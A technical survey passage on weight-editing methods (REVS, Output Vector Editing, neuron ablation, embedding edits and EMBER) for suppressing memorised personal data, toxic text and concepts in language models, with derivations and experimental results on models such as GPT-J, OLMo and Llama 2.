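In 2022, Geva and colleagues showed that the scores $w_t \cdot v_i$ give each neuron its own fixed ranking of the vocabulary. The input affects only the activation $m_i$, which scales all the scores equally.

They also examined whether feed-forward blocks mostly raise good candidates or push down bad ones. Using 2,000 text examples and a 24-layer GPT-2, they looked at the ten strongest neuron contributions in a layer when a token gained or lost first place. When the model's eventual output moved into first place for good, these neurons gave it an average score of 1.3. When a leading token lost first place, its average score was 0.1, so the neurons had barely pushed it down in total. It lost the lead mainly because they raised other tokens. In the last few layers, however, some dominant neurons strongly lowered the leading token.

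This result shaped an early attempt to reduce toxic text. Geva and colleagues strengthened ten neurons that promoted harmless words such as "safe" and "thank", rather than weakening the neurons that promoted insults. They found the ten neurons by hand in less than five minutes and fixed their activations at 3 while GPT-2 generated text. They tested the method on 1,225 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic continuations and used an automatic classifier to evaluate the results.

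| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten neurons chosen by hand | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten neurons chosen by automatic grading | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Ban on listed words | 46.9% | not reported |

The hand-picked neurons reduced toxicity much more than a word ban did, but they made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Some loss is unsurprising, because the ten neurons now pushed the model towards the same words at every position, whatever the text was about. The automatically graded neurons raised perplexity about half as much as the hand-picked ones, but removed only a fifth as much toxicity.

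Most neurons, however, mix several concepts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) measured how strongly a neuron's scores concentrate on a few tokens. Among neurons that earlier researchers had singled out for encoding a single concept, the median neuron had more concentrated scores than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and than 95% in OLMo-7B. The researchers could also split a neuron's vector into separate directions and remove one, which switched off one function and left others working. Switching off a whole neuron to suppress one email address would remove all its functions, so REVS changes the score of a single token within the neuron.

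### The steps of an edit

Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, reimplemented REVS from its official code and listed the settings, which come from that code and from the published configuration for GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. For one memorised string, the procedure is as follows:

1. REVS picks the two rarest tokens in the string as targets. A model that cannot produce these tokens cannot reproduce the string exactly, and other text seldom needs them.
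2. The model reads the text up to a target token. REVS ranks the target at each layer, much as the logit lens does, and looks for layers where it ranks high.
3. In each of these layers, REVS takes the 100 neurons with the highest activations. Among them it prefers the neurons whose output vectors rank the target highest. It starts with five neurons and can go up to 30.
4. For each chosen neuron, REVS computes the scores of all tokens, lowers the target's score and converts the altered list back into an output vector. It adjusts the size of the change until between 30,000 and 45,000 tokens rank above the target in that neuron.
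5. REVS checks where the target now ranks in the output of the feed-forward block and in the residual stream. If it still ranks too high, REVS edits more neurons.
6. The model processes the text again before REVS edits the next layer, so the later edits take the earlier ones into account.

Step 3 needs both conditions because a neuron promotes the target only if it is active and its vector favours the target. REVS also accounts for the sign of the activation, since lowering the target's score in the output vector would raise the target in the stream if the activation were negative.

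The search in step 4 starts by lowering the score by 10, then multiplies the change by 1.3 or 0.8, for up to 100 attempts. None of this requires gradients.

REVS aims for a certain rank, whereas a logit penalty lowers the target's log-odds by a fixed amount. Two tokens ranked 2,000th can have very different probabilities, depending on how far ahead the leading tokens are. The same rank is also nearer the bottom in a smaller vocabulary. GPT-J has about 50,000 tokens, so the window in step 4 leaves some room below the target. Llama 2 has only 32,000, and the same setting pushes the target into the lowest 2,000. Hakimi and colleagues therefore also tested a version with ranks scaled to the vocabulary size.

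### Why other tokens move

Step 4 runs into the softmax bottleneck, because a neuron's output vector $v$ has only $d$ coordinates and the list of scores has one entry for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. If $W$ is the unembedding matrix with one row per token, the list is $s = Wv$. Lowering only the target's score by $a$ gives the list

$$s' = s - a e_t ,$$

where $e_t$ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. Generally, no output vector produces exactly $s'$.

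REVS therefore uses the pseudo-inverse $W^+$, a matrix that finds the vector whose scores come closest to the requested list in total squared error. If we ignore normalisation, the new vector is

$$v' = W^+ s' = v - a W^+ e_t ,$$

and the scores it actually produces are

$$W v' = s - a P e_t , \qquad P = W W^+ .$$

The target's score falls by $a P_{tt}$, and the score of any other token $j$ changes by $-a P_{jt}$. The error comes from the edit, because the pseudo-inverse recovers the original vector up to rounding when the scores are left unedited. Hakimi and colleagues measured an error of at most 0.4% for this unedited case in Llama 2.

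The earlier model with two dimensions and four tokens shows what happens. Suppose REVS tries to lower "doctor" by 10 in one neuron's output vector:

| Token | Requested change in score | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | −10 | −4.0 |
| nurse | 0 | −2.4 |
| gravel | 0 | +4.0 |
| of | 0 | −1.4 |

"Doctor" falls by less than half the requested amount, and "gravel" rises by as much as "doctor" falls. "Gravel" gains 8 points relative to "doctor", but "nurse" gains less than 2.

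The share of a requested change that the target token receives, $P_{tt}$, lies between 0 and 1. Its average over the vocabulary is $d/V$ when the columns of $W$ are independent. OLMo-7B has 4,096 dimensions and 50,304 token scores, so the average is about 8%. At this average, a requested drop of 10 lowers the target's score by only 0.8. The root of the summed squares of the unintended changes to other tokens' scores is about 3.4 times the target's drop. If those changes were all the same size, each would be only about 0.01. In practice, some scores change much more than others, depending on how their tokens' vectors relate to the target's.

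The search in step 4 can make up for the shortfall by specifying a larger change, but the unintended changes then grow in the same proportion. These are the changes within a single neuron. During generation, the neuron's activation multiplies them, other edited neurons add their own, and the altered stream affects what the remaining layers compute. The neuron also writes its new vector in every text that activates it, including texts unrelated to the memorised string.

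### What the edits removed and damaged

The first version of *REVS* (2024) described experiments on GPT-J with two kinds of personal data. The model had memorised email addresses during its original training, and the researchers had fine-tuned it to memorise invented social security numbers. The version published in 2025 added memorised web addresses.

The researchers compared REVS with two other ways of changing weights. Constrained fine-tuning trains the model to make the target less likely but limits how far the weights can move. MEMIT inserts many new facts into feed-forward layers at once. Since no new fact replaces a deleted email address, they modified MEMIT to lower the target's probability instead.

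The evaluation used four measures. Efficacy is how well an edit keeps the target away from the top of the model's ranking when the model is given the prompt used for the edit. Generalisation is the same for other prompts that lead to the target. Specificity is how often the model still produces similar strings that the edit was supposed to leave alone. The fourth measure is perplexity on general text.

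Ashuach and colleagues report that REVS removed the targets better than the other methods. They also tested whether a target remained readable in the model's intermediate layers after it disappeared from the output. If it does, the edit has hidden the target only from ordinary users, and someone with access to the weights may still recover it. REVS resisted such attempts better than the alternatives. One likely reason is that it edits many layers, not just those near the output. In Hakimi and colleagues' runs on OLMo-7B, about half of its updates fell outside the last eight of 32 layers. But a target that no longer ranks high at any layer may still be present in a form that this test misses.

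An edit can damage strings that resemble the target while barely changing perplexity, because perplexity averages over all the tokens in a text and few of them belong to email addresses or identity numbers. Suppose one token in 10,000 belongs to such a string, and an edit raises the loss on each such token by 5 nats, which makes the correct token about 150 times less likely. The average loss then rises by 0.0005 nats, and a perplexity of 10 becomes 10.005.

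Demoting the tokens of one string could plausibly harm similar strings. Two social security numbers can share digit tokens, and even the rarest token in one may occur in another. Two email addresses may activate the same neurons, because they follow similar text and have the same format. The specificity score doesn't separate these causes, so we can't use it to determine whether choosing different tokens or different neurons would help more.

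How serious such a loss is depends on the use. Someone removing private data may not mind if the model also forgets other people's social security numbers, but it matters more if removing a private email address also makes the model get a company's public support address wrong. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that REVS preserves the integrity of the model, but perplexity can support this only for general text.

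Perplexity and specificity also don't measure how often REVS stops the model from producing a suppressed token in a harmless sentence. This can happen when a fragment of an email address is also part of an ordinary name or word. Hakimi and colleagues later tested for this when they compared REVS with their own editing method, and neither method did better on every model and measure.

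## Least-squares edits to neuron outputs: Output Vector Editing

REVS needs hundreds of small updates to demote the tokens of one memorised string. Output Vector Editing (OVE), which Hakimi and colleagues introduced in 2026, changes the same kind of vector but calculates each change in a single step. In its main setting, it makes at most five changes per passage. On OLMo-7B, OVE suppressed more memorised passages than REVS but did more damage in other texts that needed the same tokens. On three other models, REVS suppressed more passages.

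### Changing what a neuron writes instead of switching it off

The simplest way to stop a neuron from promoting a token is to set its activation to zero. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, tried this on BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. They trained it on Enron emails, estimated how much each neuron contributed to reproducing private details, and switched off 200 of its roughly 37,000 feed-forward neurons. They measured memorisation by exposure, a base-2 logarithmic score of how highly the model ranks the correct number among possible numbers. For 20 memorised phone numbers, exposure fell from 15.7 to 9.8, which means the correct number typically moved about 60 times further down the ranking. Perplexity on other Enron emails rose only from 3.07 to 3.11, but the increase was noticeable when they switched off more neurons.

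A neuron that helps to reproduce one passage usually has other uses. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, compared five ways of finding the neurons behind a memorised sequence. With the best method, switching off 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B made the model forget 57.7% of the sequence's memorised tokens on average. But with all five methods, it was hard to erase one sequence without damaging others, because the neurons they found also helped to reproduce other memorised text. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *GSS*, object that interventions that apply everywhere mostly affect tokens that the model predicts without memorisation, because memorisation affects only some tokens some of the time.

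Hakimi and colleagues gave OLMo-7B the prompt "Beijing is in the country of" and varied the activation of one neuron in layer 7 from −100 to 100. Different ranges of activation produced different next tokens, which shows that a single neuron can affect the prediction of several tokens. OVE leaves the activation alone and edits the neuron's output vector to try to change its effect on one token while keeping its effects on others.

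### Finding the neurons

OVE starts from a prefix and the continuation that the model has memorised. It picks an anchor, Hakimi and colleagues' term for a position in the continuation, and tries to stop the model from writing the memorised token there. The simplest version picks the position of the first token that isn't a punctuation mark, a single letter or a stopword. Lowering the score of a stopword such as " the" would disturb nearly every text.

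To find neurons to edit, OVE first estimates which feed-forward layer matters most for the target token. It scores each neuron's contribution in that layer with a measure based on the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates) and takes the top few. Of these, it keeps only the neurons whose output vectors rank the target among the 50 highest or 50 lowest tokens in the vocabulary.

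Output Vector Editing also keeps neurons that rank the target near the bottom, because they raise the target's logit when their activation is negative. Reversing the score makes them lower the logit instead, just as it does for neurons with a positive activation and a high score.

The effect of OVE depends heavily on which neurons it edits. In the first version of the study, editing randomly chosen neurons substantially changed the continuation in only 0.8% of cases. Sometimes no neuron passes the filter, so OVE can't edit anything at that position.

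### The update and the realised fraction

Let $v$ be the output vector of a chosen neuron and $s_t = w_t \cdot v$ its score for the target token. OVE requests a new score of $-\beta s_t$, with $\beta = 20$. This amounts to a change of

$$\delta = -(1 + \beta)\, s_t = -21\, s_t$$

for the target and zero for every other token. As with REVS, the vector has too few coordinates to meet such a request exactly, so OVE looks for the change $x$ with the smallest total squared error across the vocabulary:

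$$\min_x \; \lVert W x - \delta e_t \rVert^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $W^\top W x = \delta w_t$, and the edited vector is

$$v' = v + \delta\, (W^\top W)^{-1} w_t .$$

Hakimi and colleagues store the token vectors as columns instead of rows and call the target's vector $u_t$, so they write the update as $\delta (W W^\top)^{-1} u_t$. The inverse depends only on the model, so it only needs to be computed once. The edit needs no gradients.

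For the same neuron and token, *REVS* moves the output vector along exactly the same line as OVE. REVS adjusts the size of the change until the token reaches the desired rank, while OVE uses a single fixed target and keeps whatever change results.

To see how much of the request takes effect, we can multiply the edited vector by $w_t$:

$$w_t \cdot v' = s_t + \delta\, c_t , \qquad c_t = w_t^\top (W^\top W)^{-1} w_t .$$

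The realised fraction $c_t$ is the share of the requested change that the target's score receives. It equals $P_{tt}$, the quantity that limits REVS, and averages $d/V$ over the vocabulary. It is higher for tokens whose vectors point in directions that fewer other token vectors share. The unembedding matrix is enough to calculate $c_t$ for every token before any editing.

Substituting $\delta = -21 s_t$ gives the new score:

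$$s_t' = s_t\,(1 - 21\, c_t) .$$

The score changes sign only if $c_t$ is greater than 1/21, or about 4.8%, in which case the neuron suppresses the target in the contexts where it used to promote it. Below 1/21, the neuron still promotes the target, but more weakly.

As an example, take a neuron with an activation of 3 that gives a score of 2 to each of two tokens. One token has a realised fraction of 8%, close to the average in OLMo-7B, and the other has 3%. OVE edits the neuron for one of them at a time:

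| | Realised fraction of 8% | Realised fraction of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Requested change in score | −42 | −42 |
| Actual change in score | −3.36 | −1.26 |
| New score | −1.36 | 0.74 |
| Contribution to the logit before the edit | +6 | +6 |
| Contribution to the logit after the edit | −4.08 | +2.22 |
| Contribution if the neuron is switched off | 0 | 0 |

OVE suppresses the 8% token more than switching the neuron off would, but it suppresses the 3% token less, since the neuron keeps 37% of its original push on that token. The edit is also less precise when the realised fraction is low. The combined unintended changes to other tokens' scores are 5.7 times as large as the change in the target's score at 3%, compared with 3.4 times at 8%.

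Raising $\beta$ would lower the threshold, but it would also push tokens already above it much further down. With $\beta = 100$, the 8% token's score would go from 2 to about −14, and the unintended changes would grow almost fivefold.

### Several positions under a fixed budget

To reproduce a passage word for word, the model has to get every token right, so an edit can interrupt it at any point. The first suitable token may be a poor choice, either because its realised fraction is low or because the neurons behind it do not pass the filter.

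The multi-anchor variant, OVE-MA, estimates how much suppression each of several positions in the continuation would provide relative to the weight change it requires. It then allocates a fixed number of vector updates to the positions with the highest ratios. The study tested 5 and 20 updates per passage.

A short calculation shows what such a ratio favours. Suppose we measure suppression by the direct drop in the target's logit, ignoring normalisation and the response of later layers. For a neuron with activation $m$, this drop has size $|m \delta| c_t$, and the output vector moves by a distance of $|\delta| \, \lVert (W^\top W)^{-1} w_t \rVert$. The ratio is

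$$\frac{|m|\, c_t}{\lVert (W^\top W)^{-1} w_t \rVert} .$$

The neuron's original score cancels out. The remaining expression gives more weight to positions where the neuron is strongly active and to tokens whose logits change substantially with a small change in the vector.

OVE can also edit more passages when several positions are available. In OLMo-1B, the single-position version could edit 57% of passages, and the multi-position version nearly 99%. In SmolLM-360M, the smallest model in the study, the share rose from 53% to almost 100%.

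### Results on OLMo-7B

Hakimi and colleagues scanned ten million sentences from OLMo-7B's training data and found 6,831 candidate passages. They gave the model the correct preceding tokens at every step and checked how closely its predictions matched the text. This procedure can select passages that the model would never generate on its own, because an early mistake doesn't affect later predictions. For the second version of the study, published in October 2026, they had the model generate each continuation by itself. Only 634 passages, about 9% of the candidates, passed this stricter check.

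The first version, from June 2026, reported success rates of 81.5% and 85.7% for its two most effective types of edit, with at most five neurons changed per passage. These figures are not comparable with the later ones. They covered the 6,124 candidates for which the filter had found a neuron, most of which the model presumably couldn't reproduce unaided. An edit counted as successful if the new continuation differed enough from the old one according to BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. The edits were also different and mainly raised a competing token, such as the runner-up or the marker that ends a text.

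The October version tests each edited passage with 21 outputs, which the model generates using greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token), beam search (following several promising continuations in parallel) and random sampling. A passage is recoverable if the model still reproduces it in these tests.

With a budget of 5, OVE-MA left 155 of the 634 passages (24.45%) recoverable. REVS left 203 (32.02%), although it used about 75 times as many vector updates. With a budget of 20, OVE-MA left 13 passages (2.05%) recoverable.

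The number of updates does not reliably indicate how much each method changes the model. REVS makes many small changes that work only in combination. In later runs with accumulating edits, limiting REVS to its first 20 updates left about 99% of the passages recoverable. OVE makes fewer but larger changes. After 100 passages, the vectors edited by OVE-MA with a budget of 5 had moved a combined distance of 13.8 from their original values on average, compared with 3.3 for REVS.

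### Side effects of editing one passage

The study includes a test well suited to edits of this kind, which checks whether the edit has damaged prediction of the target token in other contexts that need it. The study also measures average loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and accuracy on three sets of questions. HellaSwag requires choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and a third set tests factual knowledge. The researchers restored the original weights before each new passage, so these figures measure the effect of a single edit.

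| Method on OLMo-7B | Same-token contexts damaged | Rise in loss per token (nats) | HellaSwag (points) | ARC-Challenge (points) | Factual questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVE, one position | 7.11% | 0.0010 | −0.05 | −0.16 | +0.02 |
| OVE-MA, budget of 5 | 19.31% | 0.0012 | −0.17 | −0.34 | +0.02 |
| OVE-MA, budget of 20 | 53.34% | 0.0051 | −0.37 | −0.55 | −0.14 |
| REVS | 4.06% | 0.0020 | −0.04 | −0.20 | +0.05 |
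| Switching off the neurons selected by OVE-MA | 4.65% | 0.0033 | −0.16 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Steering away from memorised text | 7.80% | 0.0582 | −1.00 | −1.50 | 0.00 |

Perplexity and benchmark scores hardly change under any of the weight edits. Even with a budget of 20, perplexity on WikiText rises by less than 0.1 from 16.6. Yet these edits damage more than half of the contexts that need the suppressed token. Someone who looked only at the broad measures would conclude that the edits had almost no side effects.

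OVE does so much of this damage because of the sign change. In the example with a realised fraction of 8%, the neuron added 6 to the target's logit before the edit and subtracts about 4 after it. In another text where the neuron is equally active and the target is the right word, the edit therefore lowers the target's logit by about 10. Switching the neuron off would lower it by only 6.

Switching off the neurons selected by OVE-MA damaged about a quarter as many same-token contexts as OVE-MA did with a budget of 5, but it changed the output distribution on random text about 3.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence. It also raised the loss on WikiText more. This is expected if switching a neuron off removes everything it writes, while OVE concentrates its effect on one token. The evidence is less clear with a single position, where switching neurons off still changed the distribution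 on random text more but raised the WikiText loss less.

Of the methods that suppressed passages well, REVS damaged the fewest same-token contexts. It targets the two rarest tokens in a passage and makes a smaller total change to the weights, both of which may help. On OLMo-7B, OVE-MA with a budget of 5 removed more passages than REVS but damaged nearly five times as many same-token contexts. Because the two methods removed different numbers of passages, we can't tell from these figures which would do less damage at the same level of suppression.

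For comparison, the researchers also subtracted a steering vector from the hidden states. The vector was the average difference between the hidden states for memorised and ordinary passages. Subtracting it raised the loss on general text by about 0.06 nats per token, more than ten times the increase from OVE-MA with a budget of 20. The vector changed the hidden state in every text, unlike an edit to a neuron.

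### A hundred passages in a row

Someone who wants to remove many passages can't restore the weights after each one. Hakimi and colleagues therefore edited OLMo-7B for 100 passages in succession, evaluating it after 1, 10, 25, 50 and 100. They did three runs with the same passages in different orders. The unedited model had a perplexity of 16.6.

| Method | Run | Passages recoverable after 100 edits | Perplexity | HellaSwag (points) |
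|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVE-MA, budget of 5 | 1 | 9% | 18.1 | −4.5 |
| OVE-MA, budget of 5 | 2 | 1% | 124.2 | −24.5 |
| OVE-MA, budget of 5 | 3 | 1% | 66.1 | −15.5 |
| OVE-MA, budget of 20 | 1 | 1% | 24.7 | −13.5 |
| OVE-MA, budget of 20 | 2 | 0% | 764.0 | −38.5 |
| OVE-MA, budget of 20 | 3 | 0% | 26.5 | −8.0 |
| REVS | 1 | 26% | 19.1 | −1.0 |
| REVS | 2 | 27% | 19.2 | −0.5 |
| REVS | 3 | 25% | 17.8 | −0.5 |

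The order of the passages made little difference with REVS, but with OVE-MA the same 100 passages led to a slightly worse model in one order and a badly broken one in another. The OVE-MA figures for single edits did not predict this. If each edit added 0.0012 nats to the loss, 100 edits would raise perplexity from 16.6 to about 18.8. The first run with a budget of 5 ended close to that value, but the other two ended far above it.

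The first version of the study also shows how suddenly a model can fail. In a run that replaced memorised tokens with asterisks at a strong setting ($\beta = 200$), perplexity was 205 after 10 edits, 1,172 after 50 and 1.5 billion by the 100th. Edits that promoted the end-of-text marker destroyed the model within 10 passages. Nevertheless, 99.4% of the edits in that run counted as successful, because a model that produces nonsense no longer reproduces memorised passages. The near-zero recovery rates in the worst OVE-MA runs may partly reflect the same problem.

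It is not settled why the damage accelerates for OVE, but one possible reason is that earlier edits can make later ones larger. The requested change is always 21 times the neuron's current score for the token, so an edit that increases the neuron's score for another token also increases the change requested when that token is edited later. OVE-MA also selects neurons on the already edited model, so the order of the edits affects which neurons it selects.

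Studies of methods that insert new facts into models describe similar growth. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) derives that, under a basic version of such a method, the expected squared size of an edited weight matrix grows exponentially with the number of edits. Each edit starts from weights that earlier edits have changed. The measured growth fitted the prediction.

Such a collapse can come late. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), researchers used MEMIT to apply 2,000 edits to a Llama 3 model in rounds of 100. Both the edits and the model's general abilities held up well for about ten rounds, then deteriorated rapidly until almost nothing was left. Over the same period, the directions that the edited weights amplify most rotated gradually away from their original orientations.

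*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) finds in a theoretical analysis that the disturbance would grow at most linearly if the main directions of the model's hidden states stayed fixed. In its measurements, however, these directions drifted quickly, especially those along which the states normally vary least, so later edits acted on a model with a different internal geometry. MEMIT and its relatives change the model differently from OVE, so these results support the general pattern of compounding damage but don't prove that OVE's damage has the same cause.

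A safer procedure would check the model after each edit and undo any edit that does too much damage. Hakimi and colleagues suggested such checks, or a limit on the total change per layer, but did not develop either.

### The reversal on other models

The researchers repeated the comparison on Llama 2 7B, OLMo-1B and SmolLM-360M, using 205 to 300 passages for each model. The table also gives the average realised fraction, which is the number of dimensions divided by the vocabulary size.

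| Model | Average realised fraction | Recoverable: OVE-MA 5 | Recoverable: OVE-MA 20 | Recoverable: REVS | Same-token damage: OVE-MA 5 | Same-token damage: OVE-MA 20 | Same-token damage: REVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 8.1% | 24.5% | 2.1% | 32.0% | 19.3% | 53.3% | 4.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 12.8% | 57.7% | 18.0% | 14.0% | 4.3% | 16.0% | 12.4% |
| OLMo-1B | 4.1% | 90.2% | 84.4% | 36.1% | 3.7% | 6.0% | 9.2% |
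| SmolLM-360M | 2.0% | 72.7% | 65.3% | 14.0% | 5.5% | 8.2% | 5.6% |

On all three models, REVS suppressed more passages than OVE-MA, even when OVE-MA had a budget of 20. At that budget, the gap was small on Llama 2 and very large on the two smaller models. With a budget of 5, OVE-MA did no more same-token damage than REVS on these models, as expected given how few passages it suppressed.

The realised fraction offers a partial explanation. In both small models, its average is below the 4.8% at which a neuron's contribution changes sign. A neuron edited for an average token would keep about 15% of its contribution in OLMo-1B and 59% in SmolLM-360M. REVS increases the requested change until the token has fallen far enough, so a low fraction means it needs more attempts but doesn't leave the edit weak. These averages cover the whole vocabulary, however, and the fraction may differ for the tokens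 that OVE edited.

A comparison with switching neurons off supports the same explanation. When the researchers edited a single position in Llama 2, the model still reproduced 63% of the passages under greedy decoding after OVE and 85% after they switched off the same neurons. In OLMo-1B, switching off worked slightly better, leaving 88% compared with 92% for OVE. The two were almost equal in SmolLM-360M. OVE thus had a clear advantage only in Llama 2, the model where the average token is well above the threshold. The fraction can't explain everything, because Llama 2 has the highest average of the four models and REVS still suppressed more than OVE there.

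REVS achieved its result on Llama 2 with much more damage to the model's general performance than OVE-MA caused. The loss on WikiText rose by 0.87 nats per token, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.4, and accuracy on factual questions fell by 8.8 percentage points. With OVE-MA and a budget of 20, the loss rose by less than 0.001 nats. Part of the damage came from REVS's fixed rank settings, which are too extreme for Llama 2's smaller vocabulary. With ranks scaled to the vocabulary, the loss still rose by 0.56 nats, and 21% of the passages remained recoverable. For Llama 2, OVE-MA with a budget of 20 seems the better choice for most purposes.

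On SmolLM-360M, by contrast, REVS did better. OVE-MA with a budget of 20 raised the loss by 0.10 nats, about ten times as much as REVS, and left far more passages recoverable. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that neither method is generally better at limiting side effects. Anyone choosing between them would have to test both on the model they plan to edit.

### What OVE leaves out of reach

OVE can only remove a passage if someone has identified both the passage and a prefix that triggers it. For models with unpublished training data, such as Llama 2, the researchers had to search a public substitute and probably missed much of what the model had memorised. They didn't test whether a paraphrased prompt brings a passage back. The edit changes the outputs of a few neurons without removing the underlying information, so an attacker may still be able to recover it, for instance by training the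 model further.

Some memorised text doesn't depend on just a handful of neurons. In the first version of the study, about 14% of the candidates for OLMo-7B resisted every configuration, including a religious text whose continuation didn't change at all. The researchers attribute such cases to redundant storage across many neurons. Attention probably plays a part too. Switching off up to five attention heads (the units that copy information between positions) suppressed 64% of the passages on which one of the strongest OVE settings had failed. This worked somewhat better when the continuation repeated words from the prefix, which a model can copy through attention.

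## Editing the input and output vocabulary matrices

REVS and OVE use the unembedding matrix to calculate their edits but don't change it. A more direct weight edit would change the target token's vector $w_t$ in that matrix. Adding a vector $\Delta$ to $w_t$ changes the target's logit by $\Delta \cdot h$ and leaves every other logit unchanged. In any one context, the edit therefore acts like a penalty on the target alone, and the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. The softmax bottleneck doesn't prevent this, because it applies to changes in the hidden state, which all tokens share.

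Unlike a logit bias, this edit changes the logit by an amount that depends on the hidden state, and it can raise the logit instead of lowering it. In the earlier model with two dimensions, "doctor" has the vector (1, 0). Halving this vector lowers the logit of "doctor" from 2 to 1 when the state is (2, 1). When the state is (−2, 1), which favours "gravel", the same edit raises the logit from −2 to −1, and the probability of "doctor" rises from 1.6% to 4.3%. No choice of $\Delta$ avoids this completely, because a vector that lowers the logit for one state raises it for the opposite state.

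One edit does limit the target's probability in every context. Suppose we replace $w_t$ with the average of the other $V - 1$ token vectors. The target's logit is then always the average of the other logits. The average of several exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of their average, so

$$p_t = \frac{e^{\bar z}}{e^{\bar z} + \sum_{j \ne t} e^{z_j}} \le \frac{1}{V} ,$$

where $\bar z$ is that average logit. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the target could never exceed 0.002%. The bound assumes that the model applies nothing between the unembedding matrix and the softmax, such as a limit on the size of logits.

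*Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proved a more general but weaker result. If a token's vector lies inside the convex hull of the vocabulary's vectors (the smallest convex shape that contains them all), some other token is always more probable. Greedy decoding therefore never picks the token, but its probability could still come close to 50%, and random sampling could pick it. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) found few tokens in trained models that can never rank first, so an edit would normally have to put a token in this position.

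Replacing the vector with the average effectively bans the token through the weights. Like a logit bias of −100, it also blocks harmless words that begin with the token. A more selective edit would choose $\Delta$ so that $\Delta \cdot h$ is strongly negative only in certain contexts, but it could raise the token's probability in others.

### Models that share one matrix for input and output

A model also has an input embedding matrix, which holds the vector that starts the residual stream for each token in the text. Many models use the same matrix for input and output, which is called weight tying. In these models, changing a token's output vector also changes how the model reads the token. If we replaced the vector for "doctor" with an average, the model would rarely write the word, but it would also fail to recognise it in a user's question.

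GPT-2 ties its input and output matrices, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 as more recent examples. Larger models more often keep the matrices separate. Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters tie them, while those with 8 billion or more keep them separate, as do all Pythia and OLMo 2 models.

A matrix shared between input and output resembles a separate output matrix more than a separate input matrix. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of OLMo-1B with a shared (tied) matrix to one with separate (untied) matrices. After fitting a linear map between the tied matrix and each untied one, the paper measured the average cosine similarity between each token's vectors in the two matrices. The similarity was 0.72 for the untied output matrix and 0.53 for the untied input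 matrix. The two versions had somewhat different training data, but GPT-Neo and Pythia showed the same pattern. Gradients from the output side are much larger early in training, and this appears to cause the bias, since strengthening the input-side gradients reduced it.

Using the same matrix for input and output doesn't make reading tokens and scoring them exact inverses. In *Rethinking Weight Tying*, Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026) point out that if we turn a hidden state into token scores and then add up the tokens' input vectors, weighted by those scores, we generally don't get the original state back. The relation between the two operations can also drift during training, so it is hard to predict how an edit that lowers a token's score will affect the way the model reads that token.

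The simplest solution is to give the model a separate copy of the matrix for output and edit only that copy. For the smallest GPT-2, this adds about 39 million parameters to a model of roughly 124 million.

### EMBER: erasing a concept from the input vectors

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, edited the input matrix instead. Their method, EMBER, is meant to remove a model's knowledge of a concept such as Harry Potter. They suspected that other erasure methods often fail because they change only the feed-forward layers and leave knowledge in the token vectors. The procedure is as follows:

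1. Collect 300 Wikipedia sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones, and take the input vectors of all tokens that occur in them.
2. Approximate these vectors as sums of shared directions, called features. If the columns of $A$ are the token vectors, the factorisation is $A \approx ZY$, where the columns of $Z$ are the features and $Y_{i,t}$ is the amount of feature $i$ in token $t$. For each feature, EMBER keeps only the largest 1% of these amounts and sets the rest to zero. It uses 100 features for Gemma-2-2B-it and 200 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.
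3. For each feature, compare its average absolute amount in tokens found only in the concept sentences with that in tokens found only in the neutral ones. Keep features for which the ratio is above 2.
4. Ask a language model to describe what the feature's tokens have in common, then ask it separately whether the description fits the concept. On average, 1.7 features per concept pass in Gemma and 2.6 in Llama.
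5. Subtract these features from the vectors of the concept's tokens:
$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} Y_{i,t}\, z_i ,$$
where $e_t$ is the token's input vector, $F$ is the set of selected features and $z_i$ is the $i$-th column of $Z$.

A strength of $\delta = 1$ removes exactly the part of a token's vector that the factorisation attributes to the concept. Larger values push the vector in the opposite direction, which often worked better. The researchers tried values up to 200. EMBER changed at most 86 token vectors per concept in Gemma and 174 in Llama.

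The researchers tested 18 concepts with four-option questions, so guessing would get 25% right. Before any edit, Gemma answered 73.3% of these questions correctly and Llama 84.4%. EMBER alone lowered these figures to 49.4% and 45.8%. The researchers also combined EMBER with existing methods that edit feed-forward layers. RMU trains the model to turn its hidden states for concept text into random-looking vectors, and CRISP trains it to suppress features that a sparse autoencoder has linked to the concept. In the relearning test, they trained the edited model on paragraphs that discussed the concept but didn't contain the answers.

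| Model | Method | Concept questions | Questions on similar topics | Concept questions after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | RMU | 43.4% | 72.4% | 56% |
| Gemma | RMU with EMBER | 29.9% | 80.8% | 47% |
| Gemma | CRISP | 32.9% | 70.9% | 55% |
| Gemma | CRISP with EMBER | 29.2% | 82.0% | 42% |
| Llama | RMU | 22.8% | 78.0% | 70% |
| Llama | RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 81.6% | 47% |
| Llama | CRISP | 36.9% | 76.6% | 76% |
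| Llama | CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 79.2% | 52% |

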